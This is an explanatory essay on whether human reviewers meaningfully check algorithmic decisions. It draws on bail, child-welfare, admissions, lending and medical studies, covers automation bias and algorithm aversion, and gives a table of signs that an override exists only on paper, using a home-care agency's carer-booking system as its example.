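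The agency is better placed because it can ask a client whether she wanted a carer, even if none came. It still can't observe how she would have slept with a carer in the house, so her answer shows whether the override matched her wishes but not whether she would have been glad of the result.

### Study designs that help

Ben-Michael and colleagues show the algorithm's recommendation to judges in randomly chosen cases. This lets them estimate how the recommendation changes the number of unnecessary restrictions, even though nobody can count those restrictions. Suppose judges see the recommendation in 1,000 cases and don't see it in another 1,000. Without it, they release 600 people who then stay out of trouble, and with it, they release 630. Because the cases were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would behave well if released. The judges who saw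 the recommendation must therefore have imposed about 30 fewer unnecessary restrictions. The method requires that defendants' behaviour doesn't depend on whether the judge saw the recommendation.

Angelova and colleagues relied on the court they studied assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when released. The researchers extrapolated from these cases to estimate what would happen if a judge released all such defendants. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates skill at predicting misconduct from a general preference for leniency.

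A third design works without knowing which decision was correct. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score that college admissions officers saw. If decisions followed the score, applicants' chances would depend on an arbitrary choice of model. This design avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers a worse score, because neither model was known to be inferior.

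The agency could randomise which proposals are reviewed, sending some to a case worker and others straight to the client. The trial would need about 6,000 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 200 to 180 per 1,000. An audit to check whether overrides are right more than half the time needs only about 200 overrides if the true figure is 60%, which means 2,000 reviewed proposals at a 10% override rate. But the trial can reveal effects that the audit misses, such as carers arriving late because the review took too long.

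Reviewers also change as they get used to a system, a problem that *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses. If a case worker sees the system's estimate on only some cases, what she learns from those cases may affect how she decides the others. The agency can reduce this effect by introducing the estimates to whole teams on different, randomly chosen dates.

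### Field studies before 2025

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unplanned test of human overrides. From August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, but the fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the correct scores for 11,802 referrals. The tool flagged the cases it rated highest-risk for investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated. Workers investigated 66% of flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

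They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They evidently used information from the call or the records that the displayed score didn't reflect. Even so, they followed more than half of the mistaken flags. The study judged decisions against the corrected score and by whether a social worker later opened a case, but it didn't measure what the families wanted.

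The bail study by Angelova and colleagues is less encouraging. It covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. Their decisions led to a misconduct rate (missed court dates or new arrests) 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

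The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an auditor couldn't have identified them by their override rates. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

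*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) had concluded from earlier studies that people are bad at deciding when to override, and that American judges often override to detain more people. The Allegheny results show that this isn't inevitable. The Allegheny workers had information from the call that the tool lacked, whereas the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant.

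Recommendations can also influence decisions without making anyone better informed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is probably because a judge who follows a recommendation gets less of the blame if the defendant reoffends.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 first-arrest cases. Judges chose between releasing people without a deposit and imposing cash bail, and went against the algorithm in just over 30% of cases. Seeing its recommendation made them agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone did worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended more unnecessary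 cash bail.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier bail study, because the two made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared the algorithm and the judges at the same release rate, while the Dane County analysis evaluated the algorithm's recommendations as given, including their strictness. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still make worse recommendations if its cut-off is too strict. The studies also used different algorithms in different courts.

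In the admissions experiment, which covered 19,545 applications, the two models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Lee and colleagues found that seeing the more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. This suggests the officers didn't simply follow the score, but officers who ignored a useful score would have produced the same result.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan officers could see the main reasons for an algorithm's recommendations. These officers didn't override much more often than the others, but their overrides were more selective and more often right, because they could spot recommendations whose stated reasons didn't fit together. As a result, they wrongly rejected fewer borrowers without a significant increase in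 risky loans, though too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

Lending records provide similar evidence. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that loan officers increased the profit from an AI's recommendations more when they had gathered "soft" information, which standard financial data leaves out. They increased it less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

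*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system. General cardiologists judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). They usually caught these, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. Review can also make good work worse. In *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, Fuqua (2026) describes a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals in which reviewers often edited a strong model's output back towards average.

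These field studies measured misconduct, repaid loans, profit, medical errors or whether a decision changed. None measured whether an override matched the affected person's wishes. A defendant's or borrower's wishes are usually obvious, but a home-care client's often aren't, so the agency can't use these figures to estimate how often its case workers judge clients' wishes correctly. It will have to collect its own data. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on human oversight more broadly is mostly conceptual or based on artificial tasks and indirect measures.

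### Automation bias and distrust of correct advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't check evidence that contradicts the machine, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The paper cites a 1992 simulation in which a checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. With an automated checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% with a traditional one.

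Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

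The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is right. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In the carer case, algorithm aversion leads to blocking decisions that should go ahead, while automation bias leads to allowing decisions that should be blocked.

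In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

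The cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when told it was still being tested (4.6%). The public made almost no distinction. Training may explain the difference between the groups, but the study can't prove it, since the cadets knew more about AI to begin with and took the survey three years after the public did.

The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably overstate distrust. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, and the number of trials suggests they included trials where the advice matched the participant's first answer. A participant who was right from the start would then count as rejecting the advice.

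One common remedy is to show reviewers how unsure the system is. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using an AI that was right on 60% of questions. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities scored 60.5%, which was not significantly better than people who saw only its answer. Probabilities didn't help on written logic questions, where people who saw them scored 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 72.5% for those who also read an AI-written explanation.

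Even with those explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. In a smaller test on the visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. The written explanations may have helped on logic questions because readers could check each step against the text. A case worker can similarly check a client's dated statement, but "80%" alone gives them little to check.

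Probabilities may be more useful for choosing whether the person or the AI should decide. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top choice was clearly ahead, and the person's answer otherwise. This is another reason to send staff the least certain proposals first, provided that the system's probabilities are calibrated.

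### Overrides that exist only on paper

Staff who approve everything may be biased, or they may have no real chance to do anything else. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload shouldn't count as automation bias. A case worker with 200 proposals to review in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and training her to be more sceptical won't help. Four signs suggest that an override is nominal:

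| Sign | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No time | Compare typical review times with how long a careful review takes | Give reviewers fewer cases, and hold each decision until they finish |
| No information | Look for records that lack the client's own words or the system's uncertainty | Show her dated statements and the alternatives, and let reviewers phone her |
| No power | Follow a sample of overrides to see whether the result changed | Have the software carry out overrides directly, and remove approvals that only overrides require |
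| No overrides ever | Compare the override rate with the system's known error rate | Add test cases with known answers, and have reviewers judge before they see the proposal |

The last two remedies come from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, which says that someone who never overrides a machine with known errors isn't reviewing it. The agency can estimate how many overrides to expect. If 20% of proposals are unwanted and a case worker catches only 30% of those, she should override at least 6% of the proposals she sees. At a 6% rate, the chance that she would override none of 50 proposals is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. One such run could be bad luck, but a team that never overrides any proposals is not reviewing them.

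The agency should respond with test cases rather than a target for overrides, because test cases reward reviewers for overriding the right proposals. Reviewers who don't know which proposals are wrong can meet a 10% target by picking at random, and errors would rise from 200 to 260. The agency can build test cases from past cases in which the client's wishes are known, and mix them with real proposals. It has to make sure that no test case leads to a visit from a carer.

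Asking reviewers to judge first shows whether they have a view of their own. The case worker would read the woman's statements, record "wants a carer", "doesn't" or "can't tell", and only then see the system's proposal. If the case worker often changes her answer after seeing the proposal, the agency can check whether the changes bring her answers closer to what clients say they want. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest adding similar friction by prompting reviewers to reflect and showing them reasons against the recommendation.

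Software can help reviewers who lack time or information without making the decision for them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that pointed reviewers to relevant passages in the documents for debt cases, where a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. A tool that searches client records could similarly help case workers, though the agency would have to check that the case workers still read the passages.

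A reviewer's lack of power is easy to miss because the records still show an override. The case worker may press "cancel", but the scheduling team may then rebook the same carer the next morning. She may also need a manager's signature to override, while approving takes one click. Making overriding as easy as approving matters most for reviewers who can only stop or continue a process, since Chiodo and colleagues warn that these reviewers are especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to intervene.

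Reviewers with enough time, information and power to override a decision may still have reasons not to. Chiodo and colleagues cite an account of effective oversight that also requires the reviewer's intentions to fit the purpose of the oversight. If the agency pays case workers a bonus for filled bookings, cancelling an unwanted carer costs them money. The agency can fix this by dropping the bonus or having someone else do the reviews.

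If the agency can't fix these problems, it should stop presenting the step as a safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, think overall accountability may matter more than having a human in the loop. To apply this, the agency would name a manager who answers for the system's mistakes and use the reviewers' time to phone clients before a carer sets out.
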